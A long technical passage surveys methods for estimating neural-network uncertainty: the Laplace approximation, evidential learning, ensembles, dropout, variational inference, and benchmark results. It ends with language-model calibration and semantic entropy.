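The last-layer Laplace approximation can be added to an already trained network. Training returns one set of weights, but other sets may fit the data almost as well. The method keeps the other layers fixed and describes the plausible last-layer weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. Its covariance matrix, S, is the inverse of the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, only values close to the trained one are plausible, whereas a nearly flat loss allows a wide range.

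A class score is a weighted sum of the features, so uncertainty about the weights carries over to the score. For a list of features φ, the variance of the score is

φᵀSφ.

For two features with uncorrelated weights, this is S₁φ₁² + S₂φ₂², where S₁ and S₂ are the variances of the weights.

Suppose a two-class network has 1,100 training examples, all with features (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and predicts each with 90% confidence. Each example adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the curvature for the first weight, and the usual penalty on large weights adds 1 to the curvature for each weight. The curvatures are therefore 100 and 1, so S₁ is 0.01 and S₂ is 1. The trained weights are about 2.2 and 0. A standard approximation adjusts the confidence for the variance v by dividing the score by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax.

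| Features | Score | Variance | Plain confidence | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (1, 5) | 2.2 | 25.01 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| (100, 0) | 220 | 100 | Above 0.999999 | Above 0.999999 |

The division acts like a temperature that varies by input. For the second input, the temperature is about 3.3 because the input has a large value for a feature that was always zero in training. A vase would have this effect on a network with a vase feature that was never active in training. The third input is just as unfamiliar, but it differs only along a direction that the data determined well, so the adjustment barely helps.

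Gillis and Trappenberg report that even a minimal treatment of this kind measurably reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks. They say its main weakness is that it ignores uncertainty about the features. If training has mapped two inputs to the same features, the formula gives both the same variance.

The method needs no retraining, only a pass over the training data to measure the curvature. Storing S in full can require too much memory. For ImageNet, ResNet-50's last layer has about two million weights, so S would have four trillion entries and take 17 terabytes. A common approximation builds S from two smaller matrices, one for the features and one for the classes, which together need about 21 megabytes.

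### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

Evidential methods train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. The network outputs a positive number, α, for each class instead of a probability, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. Vacuity, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, is the number of classes divided by that sum.

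This format can distinguish the coin from the Swahili word. For a coin known to be fair, the network might output (500, 500), and (1, 1) for the unknown word. The predicted probabilities are one half in both cases, but the vacuity is 2/1,000 = 0.002 for the coin and 2/2 = 1 for the word. Running such a network takes no longer than running an ordinary one.

The difficulty with an evidential network is training it. An ordinary network learns sensible probabilities because the usual losses are lowest, on average, when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the two kinds of loss used for evidential training lack this property. The proofs are for a single coin, the easiest case.

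The simpler kind of loss averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. Suppose the distribution for the probability of heads has mean m and variance v, and the ordinary loss is the squared error. If a toss comes out as y (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the average is

(m − y)² + v.

The variance can only increase the loss, so training pushes it to zero. The network then outputs complete certainty whether it was trained on ten tosses or ten million.

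The other kind adds a penalty for being too certain, with a weight λ that the designer chooses. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the report is still completely certain, and if λ is too large, the report never becomes certain, however many times the coin is tossed. They also computed the best possible reports for a fair coin, and the next table gives their uncertainty, from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (no certainty).

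| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

In the lower three rows, the uncertainty at least shrinks with more tosses, and the proofs don't rule out values of λ between too small and too large. But after the same 1,000 tosses, the reported uncertainty can be anywhere from 0 to 8.2 depending on λ, and the tosses don't determine which λ is right.

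A more general argument shows why a better loss wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another has no idea of its bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both expect heads on the next toss with probability one half. If a loss compares a report with a single toss, then any report has the same expected loss for both people, so the same report is best for both. No loss of this kind can reward both for being honest. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examines which losses could reward an honest report.

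Several labels for the same input would distinguish the two cases, because the first person gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/3. Most datasets have one label per input, but some have more, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human judgements for each of 10,000 photographs.

Some researchers defend evidential methods as a rule of thumb. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the proofs but argues that penalizing certainty and stopping training early can together still give a useful proxy. By contrast, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty properly, and proposes a test of whether such estimates are calibrated.

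Researchers are still extending evidential methods to larger models. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) aims to convert pretrained models into evidential ones, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies the idea to language models. If the proofs are right, a learner that uses an evidential score should treat it as a ranking to check against real mistakes, not as a measure of ignorance.

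### Costs and results

None of the methods multiplies training time as an ensemble does. In Hofman and colleagues' experiments, training one ImageNet model took about three hours on a single processor, and training ten for an ensemble took about 25 hours.

| Method | Extra training | Extra memory | Extra work per input | Largest network tested by Guo or Hofman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
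| Temperature scaling | Fit one number | One number | One division per score | ResNet-152, 60 million parameters |
| DDU | Train with spectral normalisation, then one pass over the data | Averages and spreads of the features | One density per class | ResNet-50, 26 million |
| Nearest neighbours | One pass over the data | Features of the stored examples | A search | None |
| SNGP | Train with a new output layer and spectral normalisation | Random functions and a covariance matrix | A variance, or samples from the last layer | ResNet-50 |
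| Last-layer Laplace | One pass over the data | A covariance matrix | A variance per score | ResNet-50 (possibly with more layers treated as uncertain) |
| Evidential | Train with a different loss | None | None | ResNet-50 |

Mattei and Loureiro note that nearly all large language models also use temperature scaling, mostly to control how random their text is.

Hofman and colleagues' benchmark tests the methods under the same protocol. The first task is to reject the most uncertain images and classify the rest, and the score is the accuracy on the classified images, averaged over all rejection rates. The second task is to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Unfamiliar images are called "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if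 they don't, as with close-ups of textures.

| Method | Rejecting mistakes, ImageNet | Near, ImageNet | Far, ImageNet | Near, CIFAR-10 | Far, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
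| Evidential | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

None of these methods is clearly better than the plain network at catching ordinary mistakes. This agrees with Jaeger and colleagues' earlier comparison. DDU has a tiny lead, but it uses softmax entropy for this task, so the lead doesn't come from its density model.

The best method for unfamiliar images depends on the dataset. DDU leads on CIFAR-10 but comes last on near ImageNet images. ImageNet may have too few images per class for DDU. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many, and its network has only 512 features. The ImageNet networks also started from standard pretrained weights, so spectral normalisation may have come too late to shape their features. Laplace has the highest ImageNet score in the table, 0.821, but still puts 18% of pairs in the wrong order.

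Gillis and Trappenberg's survey ranks the methods differently. It rates DDU and its relatives as comparable to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, SNGP as almost comparable, and last-layer Laplace as close to or worse than plain softmax confidence. These ratings summarise separate studies that used different networks and datasets, and many of the studies were by the methods' own inventors, so Hofman and colleagues' comparison under a single protocol is fairer.

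The comparison on images may still be unfair to SNGP and evidential learning. In a test on recognising capital letters from about 16 measurements, the plain network averaged 93% accuracy with randomly chosen training examples, while SNGP averaged at most 29% and the evidential network 18%. Accuracies that low suggest that training failed, perhaps because of unsuitable settings, and similar problems could have worsened the two methods' results on images.

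That test is one of several active-learning experiments that also bear on the choice between distance and uncertainty. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, the DDU network averaged 69% accuracy when examples were selected for labelling by epistemic uncertainty, and 84% when they were selected by total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty, which is included in the total, is high around the decision boundary, where new labels are most useful. Selecting by feature density favours unusual inputs, whether or not they are near the boundary. The most useful inputs to label may therefore depend on whether the aim is to improve accuracy or to avoid surprises.

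## Uncertainty estimates from many networks or many weight settings

Networks that fit the training data about equally well can still disagree about a new input, and several methods estimate uncertainty from that disagreement. These methods usually need several forward passes per input, unlike the single-network methods, and some need several training runs.

### Averaging over weights

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over all possible sets. The designer starts with a prior, a distribution that reflects how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that this setting gives to the training labels, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This produces the posterior. The prediction for an input x is the average over the posterior,

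p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where y is the class, w is a setting of the weights and D is the training data.

Suppose the coffee robot's network could have only three weight settings, A, B and C, all equally plausible at the start. They give the training labels probabilities of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, so their posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The robot then encounters a vase, and the probability that it can safely reach across the surface is 0.9 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.5 under C. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Ordinary training would have returned either A or B, so the robot would have been 90% sure that reaching was safe or 90% sure that it was unsafe.

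This calculation is impossible for a real network. A program can easily multiply the prior by the fit for any one setting of the weights, but rescaling requires the sum of these products over all settings. If each of 100 weights had ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ settings, and image classifiers have millions of weights. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the nonlinear units and the large number of parameters, and compares the problem to exact inference in graphical models, which is NP-hard.

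Neither the exact uncertainty nor the exact decision boundary of a large network can be computed in practice, so a fair comparison is between approximations of each. Uncertainty estimates take relatively little computation because they are inexact and come without guarantees. A verifier can sometimes prove that no small change to an input alters the answer, but agreement among any number of networks proves nothing about the input. Even the exact posterior would depend on the designer's choice of prior and network type.

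### Splitting the total

Several predictions for one input can be combined into a single measure of uncertainty, usually the entropy of their average. Entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the average predicted probability of each class. With two classes, it is 1 bit when the probabilities are equal and 0.47 bits when they are 90% and 10%.

The standard method splits this total in two. The average of the members' own entropies represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, the mutual information, measures how much the members disagree and represents the epistemic part.

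| Probabilities from two members | Total | Members' own entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0 |

The first row is like the earlier Swahili word and the second is like the coin, but a learner that used only the total would treat them the same.

The third row shows a known weakness. The two members favour different classes, yet the measured disagreement is almost zero because neither is confident. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this criticism and some alternatives that compare the members in pairs. One of them averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over all pairs. It gives 1.27 bits for the first row and 0.06 for the third, so the third row's disagreement still comes out low. It can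 also become infinite if one member gives a class zero probability.

For numerical predictions, the same split uses variances. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 (the variance of the two predictions), and the total is 5.

### How the approximations work

A deep ensemble is the simplest approximation. An engineer trains the same type of network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and averages the predicted probabilities. Ensembles commonly have five members, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. They attribute the method's success to the shape of the training loss, which has many separate valleys. Different starting weights lead to different valleys, and networks from different valleys differ more in their predictions than networks from the same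 one.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each step, and engineers normally switch it off afterward. If they leave it on, each forward pass uses a different random part of the network, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

Suppose a score is the sum of two contributions of 2 each. If dropout independently removes each contribution half the time and doubles those that remain, the score is 0, 4 or 8, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.83. If it removes each contribution a tenth of the time and scales up the rest to keep the average at 4, the standard deviation falls to 0.94. The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. For fixed weights and a fixed rate, the spread is also the same whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million.

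Variational training approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, which it adjusts to match the posterior as closely as possible. This distribution is usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, so the program stores a mean and a spread for each one. At each step, the program draws a set of weights, measures how well they fit some of the data, and adjusts the means and spreads, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages their outputs.

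The standard variational objective penalises putting probability on weights that fit the data badly much more than it penalises leaving out weights that fit well. If the posterior has two separate peaks, a Gaussian wide enough to cover both would also cover the bad weights between them, so training tends to fit only one peak. The resulting uncertainty estimate leaves out the disagreement between the predictions from the two peaks.

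Sampling methods instead move through the possible weights so that they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A simple version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving. The program periodically saves the weights and treats the saved networks as an ensemble. With unlimited time the samples would follow the true posterior, but moving from one low-loss region to another can take an extremely long time. Researchers have used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that requires a great deal of computation, to produce reference posteriors. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from these references.

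Another approach, the Bayesian bootstrap, retrains the network many times, each time randomly changing how much each training example counts. In *Ribbon*, Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026) avoid the retraining by calculating how much each example affects the weights of one trained network, then estimating how far the weights would shift under each reweighting. With plenty of data and correct modelling assumptions, the result matches a version of the Laplace approximation. They tested the method on small problems, such as handwritten digits and house prices.

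### Sharing weights between members

Shared-weight ensembles are meant to produce predictions that disagree without training several full networks. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix, and each member multiplies its rows and columns by its own learned numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000.

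Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared the methods using an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested the network on heavily corrupted versions of the images and on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. The detection score uses the same scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detecting unfamiliar images | Disagreement on unfamiliar images |
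|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 32.3% | 0.893 | None |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 20.6% | 0.924 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 0.888 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree, so it performs like a single network. In a separate test on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and nearly always gave the same answer. The deep ensemble is clearly the best, but on corrupted images it is right only 57.5% of the time, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

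Zamyatin and colleagues trained for only 75 epochs (passes through the data), and they acknowledge that the inventors of BatchEnsemble got better results with larger networks and longer training. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) finds that the method performs about as well as a deep ensemble on tables and time series. So sharing weights doesn't always remove useful disagreement, but an engineer should measure the disagreement before relying on it.

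Other methods save weights from a single training run. A snapshot ensemble repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the training steps and saves a copy of the network whenever the steps are smallest. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights reached late in training. Gillis and Trappenberg note that both methods usually stay within one valley of the loss.

### What the methods cost

The table gives costs relative to one ordinary network.

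| Method | Training runs | Memory for weights | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 networks | 5 |
| Dropout sampling | 1 | 1 network | Often 10 to 50 |
| Variational training | 1, at roughly twice the cost | 2 numbers per weight | 1 per sample |
| Langevin or other sampling | 1, often very long | 1 network per saved sample | 1 per saved sample |
| Snapshot ensemble of five | 1 | 5 networks | 5 |
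| BatchEnsemble of five | 1 | Slightly more than 1 network | 1 combined pass with about 5 times the arithmetic |

The best method depends on whether training computation or prediction time is more limited. Dropout requires no extra training, but 50 passes per prediction could be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as a single network but needs only five passes, which can run in parallel on separate processors. For the largest models, even a second training run may be impractical.

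Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of compute, because an ensemble of five networks gets five times as much training as a single network. They also cite work showing that the ensemble's advantage shrinks once its members are properly calibrated, and that methods that use less compute can provide much of the same benefit.

### Results on large vision networks

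In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble of three ViT-B/16 networks, transformers that classify images by dividing them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained each network from scratch, first on about 21,000 classes and then on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Measure | One network | Ensemble of three | Ensemble with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
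| Accuracy | 80.67% | 82.19% | 82.19% |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of images it can answer with 5% errors | 64.15% | 67.58% | 67.92% |
| Error rate on the most confident 80% | 9.81% | 8.54% | 8.49% |
| Detecting near unfamiliar images | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.780 |
| Detecting far unfamiliar images | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.912 |

The paper labels the calibration errors as percentages, but they make much more sense as fractions, which would make them 1% and 3%. Before temperature scaling, the ensemble is less well calibrated than a single network, probably because averaging lowers confidence while accuracy rises. Temperature scaling corrects this but removes some of the gain in detecting unfamiliar images.

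To keep its error rate at 5%, a learner would need to ask about 36% of the images with one network and 32% with the scaled ensemble. This is a modest reduction for three times the computation, and part of it comes from the ensemble's better accuracy. Rejecting the least confident fifth of images cuts the error rate by 49% for one network and by 52% for the unscaled ensemble, so the ensemble is only slightly better at identifying its own mistakes.

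Ensembles that use less compute did less well. Packed-Ensembles, which trains several smaller networks side by side, reached 79.23% accuracy and could classify 62.01% of images at a 5% error rate, both worse than one ordinary network. MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network, lost a little accuracy (80.59%) but could classify 65.67% of images at that error rate.

Lafage and colleagues also tested dropout on a different task, labeling every pixel of a street scene. With ten passes, dropout improved the detection of unfamiliar objects from 0.813 to 0.832, but it reduced the share of pixels that the network could label at a 5% error rate from 96.8% to 94.3%. Dropout can therefore help with unfamiliar inputs while making ordinary mistakes harder to catch. An ensemble of four improved both measures, to 0.840 and 98.5%.

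Hofman and colleagues found a similar difference between the two tasks on ImageNet. The plain network was hard to beat at rejecting its own mistakes, but it was clearly worse than deep ensembles at detecting images very unlike the training data. If a learner mostly sees familiar inputs, the extra networks may not be worth the extra computation.

Variational training now also works on fairly large networks. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to ResNet-101 (43 million parameters) and ViT-L-32 (305 million). Kim's method matches the slope of the log posterior, which a program can calculate without summing over all weight settings. Both networks started from pretrained weights, which also served as the centre of the prior. The table gives error rates for the larger network on four collections of photographs.

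| Method | Pets | Flowers | Aircraft | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.14% | 12.51% | 54.30% | 34.08% |
| Standard variational training | 7.91% | 12.66% | 53.00% | 32.83% |
| Dropout | 8.32% | 13.21% | 53.21% | 33.83% |
| Langevin sampling | 8.65% | 12.87% | 52.91% | 33.37% |
| Laplace approximation | 8.58% | 13.52% | 53.56% | 33.86% |
| Kim's method | 7.75% | 11.97% | 52.32% | 32.50% |

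Kim's method also had the lowest calibration error in all eight combinations of network and dataset. It gave the correct answers the highest probability in six of the eight, and dropout did in the other two. On the larger network, a training step with Kim's method took 0.43 seconds and used 2.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 0.20 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes for ordinary training, and 0.30 seconds and 6.9 gigabytes for standard variational training.

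These results show that the method is practical at 305 million parameters, but not that it can replace an ensemble, because the comparison doesn't include one. Kim also gives no calibration figures for the ordinary network. The new objective is meant to avoid settling on one peak, but these experiments use one Gaussian per weight, which can't represent two separate peaks.

### How stable the rankings are

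Many comparisons of uncertainty methods use one or a few training runs. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict numbers and repeated each experiment 50 times with different training examples and random seeds. Their score measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true value, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the 50 runs.

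| Task and number of training examples | One network | Ensemble of five | Dropout | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 500 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Robot arm, 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Bicycle hire in Seoul, 100 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle hire in Seoul, 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Protein structure, 200 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Protein structure, 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

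The ranking depends on the amount of data. Dropout does much better than the ensemble in the smaller experiments, but with 2,000 examples the two are almost equal, and the ensemble is very slightly better on proteins. The variational average of 2.50 comes from a very small number of failed runs. The published mean and spread match what would result if one run had scored about 100 and the other 49 about 0.5.

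One run can also be badly misleading. For the robot arm with 500 examples, a single ordinary network's score on one run typically differed from the 50-run average by 40%, and had only a 14% chance of being within 10% of it. For bicycle hire, the paper reports a typical error of 93.6%, but the means and standard deviations in its appendix imply about 50%. Even at 50%, comparing one run of the single network with one run of the ensemble would rank them in the wrong order around 40% of the time, if the scores were roughly normally distributed.

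Zhan and colleagues trace much of this instability to the way some networks learn to predict their own variance. A large predicted variance can reduce the penalty for a bad prediction, which weakens the training signal that would correct it. Changing the objective made the results much more regular. The problem didn't appear in four classification datasets, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to image classifiers. Still, Lafage and colleagues' ensemble result comes from one group of three networks, so its smaller differences could easily change with different seeds.

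### When every member is wrong

In the bicycle experiment with 100 examples, the ensemble of five did worse on average than one network. All five members were trained on the same examples with the same objective, so they could have the same problems. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that disagreement in an ordinary ensemble comes only from the random start of training.

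If five networks each made mistakes on 10% of inputs, all five would be wrong on only one input in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but on one in ten if their mistakes were the same. The tank story is an example of shared mistakes. If brightness is the easiest way to separate the training photographs, all five networks may learn to rely on it, whatever their starting weights. They would then all label a sunny American tank as Soviet, perhaps with 99% confidence, and the measured disagreement would be zero.

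Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the average error is then 0.8 + 0.2/M for M members. Five members reduce it to 0.84, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.8.

Graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the members of a social network, seem to have this problem. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles of five raised the probability given to the correct class by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that disagreement can collapse in very large models, even between nominally independent members.

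Some methods therefore train the members to differ. One option is to penalise outputs that are too similar. Another is distributionally robust training, which prepares members for less favourable mixtures of the training data than the one they were given. If the tank photographs include a few American tanks in sunshine, a member that gives those pictures more weight may learn the shape of the tank instead of the brightness of the picture. That member would then disagree with the others about sunny American tanks, and the learner could use the disagreement as a signal to request guidance.

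Diversity doesn't always improve predictions, however. For numerical predictions, an ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance between their predictions. If the true value is 13 and two members predict 10 and 14, their average squared error is 5 and the variance is 4, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. If they instead predict 8 and 16, the variance rises to 16 but the average squared error rises to 17, so the ensemble's squared error is still 1. A learner that asks for help when the variance exceeds a fixed threshold might therefore ask more often, even though it is no less accurate.

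Gillis and Trappenberg report that credal deep ensembles, which combine robust training with members that output ranges of probabilities, detect unfamiliar inputs better than standard ensembles. Much of that evidence comes from the method's inventors, and independent tests are limited. Reweighting the training examples also can't supply missing information. If the training set contains no American tanks in sunshine, the brightness rule fits the data perfectly under any weighting. A penalty for similar outputs could push one member towards a different rule, but nothing in the data would ensure that the new rule depended on the tanks themselves.

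## Uncertainty estimates for language models

Developers can rarely afford to train several copies of a large language model to see where they disagree. One training run for a frontier model can occupy thousands of processors for months, and a developer with five times the budget would usually prefer to train one better model. Storage adds to the expense, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an ensemble of five would need 700. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the cost of full ensembles as prohibitive for such models.

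Text also changes which uncertainties can be measured, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Each step has a decision boundary, but crossing it may change only the wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.15 and "Lyon" with probability 0.05. The most likely wording has a probability of 0.5, but the three wordings that mean "Paris" have a total probability of 0.95. The useful classes here are meanings, and nobody can list them all in advance.

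The input is also discrete. A user can't change a word by 0.01, so the distance to the boundary has no obvious definition for text. Verifiers of transformers measure distances between the vectors that represent words inside the model, but most points between two such vectors don't correspond to any text. Most practical signals for language models are therefore uncertainty estimates.

### Token probabilities

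The simplest uncertainty estimate uses the probability that the model already computes for each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36, even if both are correct.

Programs often correct for the length of a text by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities, which can hide a single doubtful token. Suppose a model writes a twenty-token sentence in which one token, a year, has a probability of 0.3 and the other nineteen each have 0.99. The average corresponds to a probability of 0.93 per token, although the year is little better than a guess.

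Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because the answer is a single letter. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used them to test 15 chat models on five sets of questions. They told each model to reply with a letter, recorded the probability of that letter's token, and compared it with whether the answer was right. They gave each model two phrasings of each of 21,407 questions, for a total of 642,210 prompts.

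Most of the models were very overconfident, often giving their answer a probability above 0.95 when they were right only 60% of the time. The next table shows eight of the 15 models. Most of the names include the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column is the chance that the model gave a random correct answer a higher probability than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking right above wrong |
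|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 32.2% | 0.569 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 38.4% | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5% | 22.5% | 0.713 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 29.8% | 0.602 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 22.4% | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 9.2% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.842 |

Across all 15 models, calibration error had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.07). The weakest model, Falcon 7B, had the lowest calibration error, but its probabilities hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models tended to make this distinction better, with a correlation of 0.81. A learner could therefore use the stronger models' probabilities to decide which answers to hold back, even though it couldn't treat them as the actual chance that an answer is right.

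The trend has exceptions. Mixtral is more accurate than Llama 3.0 8B but much worse at ranking its answers, so a developer has to test the particular model. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is artificial, because real users rarely ask for a single letter. They couldn't test the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because OpenAI's programming interface doesn't provide their token probabilities.

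They also let the models abstain when the probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using 20 labelled questions. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and an abstention earned nothing. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 42.5 to 52.0. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes to begin with, so its score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4.

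### What chat tuning changes

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of which replies are better. This extra training explains why some researchers describe language models as well calibrated and others as overconfident. Plaut points out that the well-known 2022 finding of good calibration by Kadavath and colleagues applies to base models, which became better calibrated as they became more capable.

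The different training objectives probably account for much of the change. Training heavily penalizes a base model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next, which discourages false certainty. Training on people's preferences does not include this penalty. Plaut concludes that chat tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it, since token probabilities predict correctness in both kinds of model. Temperature scaling could correct some of the distortion.

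The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of tuning from that of the template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. It finds that tuning is the basic cause of the overconfidence and that the template makes it worse, because models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A developer who wants a second opinion from the same model might therefore do better to present the answer as someone else's.

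### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

If a model picks its answer at random from several incompatible ones, asking the question again will often reveal this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) base a score on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D).

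The method samples ten answers to the same question. A second model then groups them by meaning. It checks whether each new answer and the first answer in an existing group imply each other, given the question. If they do, the new answer joins that group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the ten answers. If seven answers mean one thing and three mean another, the semantic entropy is

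−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

If all ten are paraphrases of one answer, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is zero. If no two of the ten had identical wording, an entropy calculated from the exact wordings would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with sentence-length answers. It correctly ranked 79.0% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a clear improvement over 69.1% for entropy based on wording, but it still misordered about a fifth of the pairs. It performed about equally well in models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

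The program can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes wrote "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings and reported a confabulation, although both answers were right. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wants to know, and the program has no general way to tell.

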